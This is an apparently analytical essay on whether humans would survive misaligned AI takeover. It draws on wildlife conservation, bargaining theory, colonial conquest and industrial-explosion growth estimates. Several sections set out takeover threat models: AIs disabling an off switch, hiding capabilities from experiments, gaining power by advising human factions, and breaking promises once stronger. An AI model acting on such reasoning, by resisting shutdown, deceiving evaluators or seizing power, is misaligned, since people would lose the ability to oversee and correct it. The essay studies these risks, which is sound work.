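In Mohseni's model, humans who can damage AI industry can demand a larger share of its resources, but that ability also gives AIs a reason to disarm them. Gorillas never faced this trade-off. They can't organise against us, so people have taken their forests without regarding them as enemies. Humans could organise against AI systems or build rival ones. Animals that threaten people or livestock are therefore a better guide than gorillas to how a dominant species treats one that can hurt it.

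### What people did to wolves

Wolves kill livestock and, very rarely, people. For centuries Europeans tried to get rid of them. *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland* reports that the species has lost about 30 percent of its original range because people killed wolves that preyed on livestock, and that it died out in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan. A long, deliberate campaign had left only about 100 wolves in Italy by the 1970s, according to *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*.

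*Changes in Wolf Occupancy and Feeding Habits in the Northern Apennines* estimates that Italy now has about 3,300 wolves. Germany had one pack in 2000 and 184 in 2022. *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 21,500 wolves across Europe in 2022, 58 percent more than a decade earlier.

Wolves recovered in Europe because governments made it illegal to kill them, many people left the hills and mountains for the cities, and the deer and other animals that wolves eat became more common. Wolves are no less dangerous to sheep than before, but the damage is small for a rich continent. Wolves in the European Union kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year out of 279 million, or one in 5,000. Compensation costs European countries €17 million a year, about four cents for each resident of the EU.

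People's tolerance of wolves still has limits. Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 10,807 people in 23 countries for *Europeans support large carnivore recovery*. In every country, more people supported the recovery of wolves, bears and lynx than opposed it, but in all except Spain and Portugal the most common view was that wolf numbers should stay about the same. The EU ended its strict protection of wolves in June 2025, and Sweden has announced plans to halve its wolf population.

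The United States may go further and end federal protection for wolves. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the Interior Secretary to consider doing so, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Issues Executive Order in Effort to Strip Protections* (2026). *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list* (George-Griffin, 2026) reported that a decision was close by late November and could allow ranchers to kill wolves that threaten their animals. Ranchers support the change even though wolves kill few cattle (Bolster and Aldhous, *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves*, 2026). A dangerous animal's safety evidently depends on how threatened people feel as well as on how much damage it does.

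The wolves' ability to do harm never protected them. A threat deters someone only if he can avoid the harm by behaving differently, and no shepherd could save his sheep by promising to leave the wolves alone. Humans can attach conditions to their threats, as strikers do when they offer to return to work for higher pay. If AIs did not believe humans would keep to those conditions, or found it easier to remove the threat than to meet them, being dangerous would make human survival less likely than the gorilla's history suggests.

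### Why most disputes do not end in war

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In 1995 James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since a war destroys things they could have divided. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's answer, the bargaining model of war, to humans and AIs.

Suppose two countries, A and B, both want a territory worth 1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the territory's value. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Each will accept any peaceful share above 0.4, so they can settle on any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

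More generally, if A's chance of winning is p and war destroys a fraction d, A's share can lie anywhere between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The distance between these limits is d, so a more destructive war widens the range of possible deals. Even a country with no chance of winning (p = 0) could get a share of up to d, because the stronger side would lose that much by conquering it.

In this model, the ability to resist protects people because it raises the minimum they would accept in a bargain and increases what AIs would lose by fighting them. AIs that wanted a valley would have reason to offer its inhabitants something in exchange, whereas farmers never had to bargain with gorillas for land. But wars happen, and Goldstein gives three reasons why bargaining might fail more easily between humans and AIs than between states.

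### How bargaining with AIs could fail

Two sides can't agree on a division if they disagree too much about who would win. Suppose A and B each put their own chances of winning at 70 percent. Each now expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no division of 1 can give both of them that much.

Goldstein calls this an information failure, and he thinks it is especially likely with AIs. Nobody knows how to estimate the odds of winning a war from an AI's scores on ability tests, and there have been no wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Each side might also bluff. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may assume that victory is certain and see no need to negotiate. Better measurement could help, and humans can run experiments on an AI that no government can run on a rival state. But an AI that understood the experiments might hide what it could do.

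Even if both sides know the odds, a bargain can fail because the odds are about to change. Suppose humans and AIs are evenly matched today, but humans' chance of winning will soon fall to 10 percent. Suppose also that what is at stake today is worth 1, what is at stake later is worth 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of it all.

- Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4 to each side.
- Sharing everything equally, now and later, would give each side 5.5.
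- Once the AIs are stronger, fighting will be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of what is then at stake to them, so they will never leave humans more than 0.28 of it.
- Even if the AIs gave humans everything today, humans would therefore end up with at most 1 + 10 × 0.28 = 3.8.

Both sides would prefer equal shares to war, but the AIs, whose power is growing, can't credibly promise to keep sharing equally once they no longer have to. Because of this commitment problem, humans would do better to attack while they still have an even chance, and AIs that foresaw this might attack first. Israel acted on similar reasoning in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

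Goldstein expects AIs' power to grow, perhaps in sudden jumps, as companies spend more on training them, and to grow faster still if AIs improve themselves. Gradual changes are less dangerous because humans and AIs can keep adjusting their bargain, so he proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. Some of what humans and AIs would most want to negotiate is itself a source of power, which makes compromise harder. For example, an AI that agreed to let humans keep an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

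Goldstein's remaining reason is about how destructive a war would become once it started. Enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement, by stopping at a river or not using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. Each side respects them because it expects the other to do the same.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So limiting the war is worthwhile only for a side that thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

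Humans and AIs might lack focal points to support that expectation. A country may spare its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect. Their data centres may even stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But if the AIs' power kept growing, they might later have no reason to respect it.

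All three problems make human survival less likely than a simple comparison with gorillas suggests, because gorillas cannot start a war by misjudging their chances or by fearing what humans will do later.

### Which kinds of resistance invite an attack?

Goldstein considers only AIs about as powerful as humans, as he and Salib do in their proposal for AI rights. Much stronger AIs would have no need to bargain, because a side loses less by fighting as its advantage becomes overwhelming.

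Goldstein's formulas show what happens as AIs approach that point. If humans have a 5 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, a peaceful settlement could give humans between 4 and 24 percent of the total. If the war would destroy only 1 percent, they could get no more than 6 percent. Some critics doubt that AIs would stay within the human range for long. If they are right, Goldstein's analysis would describe only a short period.

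A simpler model helps explain when a weaker party's power makes it a target. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an AI that earns one unit of reward in every period it keeps running. The AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the previous period's. Humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down in each period, and it can end that risk permanently by taking over, at some loss to itself.

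Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period. An AI that cooperates can expect a total of about 50 units, while one that takes over gets 99 units minus whatever it loses in the takeover. Takeover therefore leaves the AI better off if those losses are less than about 49 units.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The last column of the table allows for failure and shows how sure of success the AI would have to be to attempt a takeover if the only downside was being shut down if it failed.

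| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which takeover pays | Lowest chance of success at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 0 | 100 | Never pays | Never pays |

An AI has more to gain by attacking humans if they are likely to shut it down, and less if they can make an attack likely to fail or inflict heavy losses on the AI. Humans would therefore be safest if they posed little danger to an AI that left them alone and a great deal of danger to one that attacked them. They would be in the most danger if they had an off switch that an AI feared and could easily disable.

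The model leaves out trade, so its AI has no reason to value humans, and that AI also doesn't mind harming them. Saklakov models an aligned AI by giving takeover an enormous penalty, because it would violate the AI's own values. Such an AI would cooperate however likely humans were to switch it off. If an AI's confrontation incentive is zero or positive, Saklakov argues, rational humans will try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. Shutting it down would be sensible if humans could still do so safely, and while an AI is weak, a "preventive war" against it may only involve a company deleting some files.

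### Would anything lie between peace and extinction?

John Clark Levin, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks resistance would make the outcome more extreme. He was replying to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt considers how much AIs might be willing to give up to keep humans alive. Levin doubts that AI industry could kill billions of people as a side effect while the rest passively survived. He expects that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or be exterminated by it to end the threat.

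Levin also argues that societies hold up well under attack until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly. Hospitals, for instance, keep deaths low in a pandemic until they have more patients than they can treat. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres may follow once it has lost. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

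He gives these probabilities:

- 63 percent that advanced AI kills less than 1 percent of humanity;
- 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent;
- 29 percent that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

These estimates include futures in which no AI takeover happens. If a takeover did happen, Levin would expect about 89 percent of people to die. He calls the subject highly speculative, and the figures are his personal judgements rather than model results.

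Levin is probably right that people would fight if they saw a disaster coming, but displacement might not look like a disaster. A town that loses its river to a cooling plant may protest while people elsewhere keep buying what the plant helps produce. By the time most people recognised a threat to themselves, they might have little power left to resist, and AIs would then have less reason to see them as dangerous.

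Defeat also need not lead to extermination, because an AI that had won could disarm people and let them live, as human victors often do, if it cared about them slightly or still needed their work. Humans, unlike wolves, can surrender. An AI might also treat people in different places differently, whereas everyone on an aeroplane crashes together. Levin gives good reasons to think that resistance would make very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but not to rule out so many of the outcomes in between.

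### Peoples who met a stronger power

Wolves can't negotiate, and the bargaining model is of little use for very unequal opponents. Colonial history includes both negotiation and very unequal power. The peoples whom Europeans colonised could make treaties, form alliances and fight, but many still lost most of their land.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* examines how small European forces defeated much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. When Cortés captured it in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and also found local allies.

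Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies. An AI might similarly take power by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another until it became the real ruler. Humans' ability to organise, which gorillas lack, would then help the AI as well as its opponents.

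Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, shows what could happen to an ally. Cortés's men took shelter there in 1520 after fleeing Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and the Tlaxcalans joined them in the war. After the victory, Kokotajlo writes, the Spanish broke their treaties with their native allies and took over the whole region. The commitment problem fits this history well. Cortés could offer good terms when he might have died without Tlaxcala's support, but nobody could make the Spanish keep those terms once they ruled Mexico.

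The Tlaxcalans did benefit from the alliance. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader notes that the Spanish gave them a favoured status and treated them better than other peoples. The Spanish also left many local rulers in place, because they didn't speak the local languages and needed help to collect tribute. A weaker party can therefore gain something lasting from a bargain, especially if the stronger one keeps needing its help, but it may still lose its independence.

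Critics of Kokotajlo's essay object that disease explains more than strategy does. Smallpox killed many people during the war in Mexico. Kokotajlo answers that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease did not help Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand soldiers. His answer reasonably supports the claim that small forces can win quickly. It is less relevant to what happened afterwards, when disease reduced native populations so much that they could not hold their land against European settlers.

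The comparison is too hopeful because the Spanish needed native farmers, miners and soldiers, which gave them a selfish reason to keep people alive. A fully independent AI would not have that reason. The Spanish were also the same species as the people they colonised and, unlike an AI, shared their need for food, water and breathable air.

The comparison with colonial conquest is too gloomy in other respects. Developers can choose how AIs are trained and test how they behave, while the Aztecs had no such influence over Cortés. European settlers wanted farmland where people already lived, but AI industry could at first expand in deserts. AIs also run on machines that humans built and still maintain, whereas the conquerors came from places their opponents could not reach.

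Divisions among AIs would not necessarily keep them from defeating humans. The conquistadors won even though they fought one another. Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Divisions among AIs would help humans only if some of the AIs were willing to defend humans.

Japan had more success in resisting a stronger power. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it adopted Western industry and weapons within a few decades and kept its independence. Humans could similarly build AIs to defend against other AIs. But unlike warships, these AIs could have goals of their own, and humans would have to be sure that the defending AIs did not share the attackers' reasons for wanting to remove humans.

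## Would AI expansion leave time for protection to begin?

Japan kept its independence because it had a few decades to industrialise. Mountain gorillas also had time, because the Virunga population shrank slowly enough in the 1970s for researchers, charities and park services to organise while about 250 animals were still alive. Whether people would get a similar chance depends on how fast AI industry expands and how fast anyone can restrain it.

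### How fast people take land from wildlife

*Emissions Footprints of Agriculture Around the World 1970–2020* (Adlan, Hanssen and colleagues, 2025) estimates, using a land-use model based on historical records, that farmers turned 676 million hectares of natural vegetation into cropland and pasture between 1970 and 2020, an area about twice the size of India. This added 20 percent to the world's farmed area, or roughly 4 percent per decade. Farmers also abandoned 76 million hectares, so the net increase was closer to 18 percent.

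Forests are shrinking even more slowly in percentage terms. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025) estimates that deforestation fell from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million between 2015 and 2025. The world has 4.14 billion hectares of forest, so people clear about a quarter of one percent of it each year. New forest offsets more than half of that, leaving a net loss of 4.12 million hectares a year. The improvement may have stalled, since Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world* gives a net loss of around 5 million hectares a year for 2020 to 2025, mostly because of Brazil.

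These small percentages have added up to a large loss for many animals. In *Historical and projected future range sizes of the world's mammals*, Beyer and Manica (2020) mapped the habitat of 16,919 species of mammals, birds and amphibians. They compared each species' range in 2016 with the range it would have had in the climate of 1850 without farms or cities. On average, species had lost 18 percent of this natural range, and 16 percent had lost more than half.

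The damage per hectare has also increased. Species lost an average of 3 percent of their range to the first billion hectares that people converted after 1700, and 6 percent to the most recent half billion. Beyer and Manica attribute this to farming's move into the tropics, where more species live and many have small ranges. AI expansion could follow a similar pattern if it began in deserts and later reached places where many people live. The harm from the first thousand solar farms would then be a poor guide to the harm from the next thousand.

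### How long protection takes

The response lag is the time between recognising that a species is in danger and protecting it. One way to measure it is to check when endangered species came under CITES, the main international treaty restricting trade in wildlife. Eyal Frank and David Wilcove did this for 958 species that international trade endangers, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List (Princeton SPIA, *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk*, 2019).

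Some 62 percent had to wait for protection after the Red List identified the danger. Those that eventually gained it waited up to 19 years, and some others were still waiting after up to 24. The most threatened species fared no better than the rest. Of the 958 species, 28 percent had no protection under the treaty.

The longest completed wait was nineteen years, so the typical wait was shorter. But a place on the treaty's lists is only a legal step, and turning a law into effective protection may take many more years, as it did for the Virunga gorillas. Frank warns that delays could result in extinctions, and he told Princeton SPIA that trade can take a species "from common to near extinction in just a few years".

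Another 36 percent of the species came under the treaty before they appeared on the Red List, perhaps because treaty officials had information that the list's compilers lacked. People can therefore protect a species before its decline is widely recognised. This matters for humans because they are already discussing the danger from AI.

### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Today a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it, because it can't manufacture them. If robots and AI systems could do every job, factories could produce their own workforce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could expand. He assumes no new technology except artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive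 cost.

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery maker buys steel. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, its output has only three uses:

output = materials and energy used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment.

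In symbols, this is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the equipment worn out and B the equipment in place. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single industry needs 70 cents' worth of equipment to make $1 of goods a year. Each year it uses 40 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment, which leaves 55 cents for additional equipment. Then g is 0.55 / 0.70, or about 0.79 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.79 years, a little under 11 months.

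The real tables give similar results. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds a doubling time of about 15 months if factories keep their present hours, or 11 months if they run almost continuously. The cost of robots hardly affects the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks, and making robot labour free would shorten the 15-month doubling time by only about a month. Growth depends mainly on how quickly heavy industry can reproduce its own machines.

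Several things would slow AI expansion. Construction delays would lengthen the economy's doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so poorer ores would make little difference, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Without fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. But these figures assume production methods designed for human workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder adapts the methods to robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

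Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar initial figure by simpler means. One calculation starts from American manufacturers' annual output, which is about half the value of their physical capital. That suggests factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, or in one year or less if AIs ran them better than people do. The other calculation supposes that a $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar still arrive at about a year or less after allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly, which lengthens the time, and for cheaper planning and design, which shortens it.

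They expect growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Eventually, the population might double in days or weeks. They base this limit on biology, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but making robots also requires building chip factories.

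The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory calculation, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Forethought also calls its note rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

### Why the first years would be slower

An economy could not start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived. Today's factories mostly make things for people to consume, and there are too few machine tools, robots and metal works to expand everything at once. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change industry by industry while holding consumption at its present level. In his model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy takes longest because power stations need a lot of equipment and energy is already a large part of the economy.

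If factories kept their present hours, energy output would double after 4.3 years, quadruple after 6.2 and reach eight times its starting level after 7.7. Running factories around the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would lengthen it to about four.

The slow start makes human survival more likely than the headline figure of one year suggests, because people would have several years to notice the change. They would probably feel it in the price of physical goods, which Binder expects to rise as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. But he also thinks factories might hire more people during the boom, so many voters could welcome the expansion in the years when it was easiest to limit.

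### Would a few human tasks hold everything back?

Many economists expect much slower growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes an argument by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Computing power has become about 100 million times more plentiful since the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Jones argues that this is because production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest links limit total output. AI can't create land, for example, and companies and governments take time to reorganize.

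Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this idea into a mathematical model. Its main feature is that abundance in one task can't fully make up for scarcity in another. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, which produce Y₁ and Y₂, and that total output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

This is their formula with one value for how easily tasks substitute for each other. If each task produces 2, total output is 1. If machines made the first task infinitely productive, total output would rise only to 2. Moving all the workers to the second task would double its production and raise total output to 4, but growth would then stop until someone improved that task.

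When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder says that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He thinks AIs would probably have learned the last task by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti's model treats all innovation alike, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Other objections concern particular bottlenecks. One reader of Binder's series suspects that production of advanced chips would be hard to scale up,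 and Binder concedes that a broader industrial category in his tables could hide such a problem.

The two sides contradict each other less than it appears from their numbers. Binder calculates what happens once machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once the last weak links are automated, so the two sides disagree largely about when that will happen, if it ever does. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, fairly criticizes Binder for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but saying very little about how likely it is. Even some of those who disagree about timing expect growth to be extraordinary by past standards. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years, while Bayesian Investor expects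 at least 30 percent.

As long as production needs people for some tasks, these weak links slow the expansion of AI industry and let people keep some of the bargaining power that Mohseni's model describes. Full automation would remove both protections at about the same time.

### A ten-year lag at different speeds

If a quantity has a doubling time of T and the response lag is L, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during the lag.

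At its pace since 1970, the world's farmed area would take about 190 years to double. If protection took ten years to begin, farmed area would grow by about 4 percent in that time (2^(10/190) ≈ 1.04). Ten years is within the range that Frank and Wilcove found, though it is not their average. AI output that doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold over the same ten years. Protection would have to begin within about 19 days (10/190 of a year) to limit that growth to 4 percent.

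| Doubling time | Growth during a ten-year lag | Lag that keeps growth to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 190 years (farmed area) | 4% | 10 years |
| 35 years (US income per person) | 22% | 22 months |
| 4 years | 5.7-fold | 77 days |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 38 days |
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 19 days |
| 6 months | About a million-fold | 10 days |

The thousandfold figure applies only after growth has reached full speed. In one of Binder's more cautious cases, the economy reinvests half of its output and construction delays average half a year. Energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If each later doubling also took 2.3 years, energy output would grow about 11-fold in the first ten years, which is far less than a thousandfold but far more than 4 percent.

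On these estimates, people who reacted to AI expansion as slowly as they have reacted to threats to wildlife would usually be too late. If full automation arrives and harm to people grows roughly in line with output, the pace of expansion makes human survival less likely than the history of conservation suggests.

### Output is not land

That last condition does not hold exactly. At 2 percent a year, American income per person grows 2.7-fold in 50 years, while the world's farmed area grew by only a fifth between 1970 and 2020. Farmers learned to grow more on each hectare, and people spent much of their extra income on things that need little land, such as health care and software.

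An automated economy would probably not separate growth from land so easily. The output Binder describes is mostly machinery, metals, energy and factories. If the energy came from the sun, the land needed to collect it would grow almost as fast as output. Better solar panels would help only a little. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives an efficiency of 22 to 25 percent for advanced panels and a theoretical limit of about 46 percent for panels of that type. Reaching that limit would halve the land needed for a given output, which would delay the expansion across land by the time output takes to double once.

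The small size of AI industry today buys much more. If AI industry occupies a fraction f of the available land and doubles every T years, the time until it fills that land is

T × log₂(1/f).

The area of solar panels needed to power AI in 2030 could double about 15 times before it covered all the world's land, which would take 15 years at one doubling a year. By Binder's figures, the whole economy's energy use could double only a little over eight times before reaching the same limit. He calculates that solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now.

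A small start helps less than slow growth does. Halving the area that AI industry occupies today would delay the end by one doubling time, but halving its growth rate would double the time that remained. If growth accelerated, the 15 doublings would take less than 15 years. For example, if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, which is in the middle of Forethought's range, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so all 15 would take less than six years.

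Exponential growth also makes the danger hard to see. If the area used by AI industry doubled every year, it would cover an eighth of the world's land three years before it covered all of it. People who needed ten years to respond would have to begin when it covered about 145,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Nepal. Few of them would have lost any land by then, and those who had might live in remote deserts.

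People could also suffer serious harm long before AI industry ran out of space. Coal and gas would let an automated economy grow faster than solar power would, and Binder notes that burning them at that scale would ruin the climate long before the reserves were gone. An indifferent AI in a hurry would have little reason to choose solar. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links can make risks arrive sooner even while they slow growth, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. His example is a person using AI to hack the financial system. A city losing its only source of water to a cooling plant would be a similar case.

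### Could AIs respond as fast as they expand?

One reply is that AI systems would do everything faster, including noticing and stopping harm. Growth during a lag depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time (L/T), so an AI economy that doubled every year would grow proportionally no more before protection began than human farming did, provided AIs could protect people within 19 days. That seems feasible if protecting people were one of their goals. They could study satellite images every day, predict which wells a new mine would drain and change the plans before digging began.

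Forethought's account of the order of events supports this reply. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI thinking to improve earlier and faster than AI industry, because developers can run millions of copies of a new system at once, while factories take months or years to build. AIs would then have plenty of time to think during each doubling of their industry. Some responses would still be slow, since thinking can't quickly refill an aquifer or clean a poisoned river, but AIs could prevent such damage just by deciding not to build. AIs that cared about people could therefore manage the problems of rapid expansion.

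The AIs' speed would not help people if the AIs were indifferent to them. They might notice within seconds that a town was losing its river and do nothing. People would then have to rely on their own institutions, which would act more slowly than the AIs. Even an AI that obeyed every law could do great harm while the law was out of date. If a court took three years to decide how much water a group of AI factories could use, the factories could be eight times as large by the time it ruled.

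Governments may not be able to gain time by slowing the expansion, either. Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it, because any country that allowed one would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

Humans have an advantage over gorillas here because they can ask for protection before the expansion begins. A government could reserve farmland and rivers for people while AI industry was still small, or pass a law that automatically halted construction when a river fell below a certain level. Conservationists have already protected land on a large scale. FAO reports that the area of forest inside legally protected areas has grown by 251 million hectares since 1990, to about a fifth of all forest. That took 35 years, and AI industry might leave much less time, but a reserve agreed in advance does not have to grow as fast as the industry around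 it.

Such rules would remove the delay in deciding what to protect, but someone would still have to enforce them as fast as AI industry expanded. Human inspectors might arrive months after construction had finished. AI inspectors could keep up, but people would then depend on them to keep enforcing the rules as the industry around them kept doubling.

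## What would it cost AI systems to spare humans, and what kind of life would be spared?

Mountain gorillas need only two small forests, but many other species decline because saving them would require people to give up farmland, agree on limits with their neighbours or put up with an animal that eats their sheep. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about life under AI systems far more capable than people, argues that AIs would have to give up much less to keep humans. Its argument also covers farm animals, which suffer because harsh conditions make meat and eggs cheap, whereas AIs with no use for humans would save nothing by treating them badly.

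### How small the bill could be

In 2023 Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in 2025, in his notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research. Both treat delay as the main loss from sparing humans. To keep people alive, AIs would have to build more carefully on Earth or pause while they moved everyone to safety. Christiano guesses this would take about a month, and Greenblatt thinks it would probably take less. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move out of the AIs' reach during the delay, but this happens very slowly compared with the billions of years in which AIs could use the rest.

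One trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on many causes, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If AIs cared about humans even as much as people care about minor causes, they could easily spare the resources to save us. Because saving us would take so little, human survival is more likely than the history of wildlife suggests.

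Yudkowsky accepts that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources but denies that an AI would therefore do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He could grant 2.2 billion such requests, but he could spend $77 on many more things than that.

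*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with an anthill. Most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't. Eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts of power, and an AI would have to value keeping them alive above every other use of that energy. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, it would also have to keep a gap aligned with the Earth as it orbits, so that sunlight could get through, and aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet.

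Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that an indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny amount of resources to spare humans. The comparison with Arnault is less convincing for an AI that cares slightly about humans, because humans built it and wrote most of what it learned from, so theirs would not be one anonymous request among billions.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt tries to work out how many people would survive if misaligned AIs had already taken over. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

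1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and works.
3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles in step 2. This lowers the 20 percent to about 15.
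4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for this, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25 percent. This includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.
5. There is an 8 percent chance that AIs kill many people because they want to, or do something to them that is as bad as death. The chance that they do this to everyone is 4 percent.
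6. If expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover itself kills a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

Greenblatt combines these into about a 25 percent chance of extinction. Treating the three causes as independent gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected death toll is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of humanity. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions.

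Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The numbers are still useful because they show where people disagree, which is mostly over the first step. One reader replied that he would put the chance of even a little care at 10 to 15 percent at most. That would lower the 68 percent in step 2 to between 8 and 12 percent if the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning stayed the same.

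They disagree even more about kindness, the motive relevant to the conservation analogy. Much of Greenblatt's 85 percent comes from the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward AIs for keeping humans alive. He thinks there is roughly a 50 percent chance that AIs would be kind enough to do so without a reward, while the reader thinks there is about a 1 percent chance that training would produce such a preference. The reader argues that if developers could make an AI care about real people, and not some distorted substitute, they could probably have prevented the takeover too.

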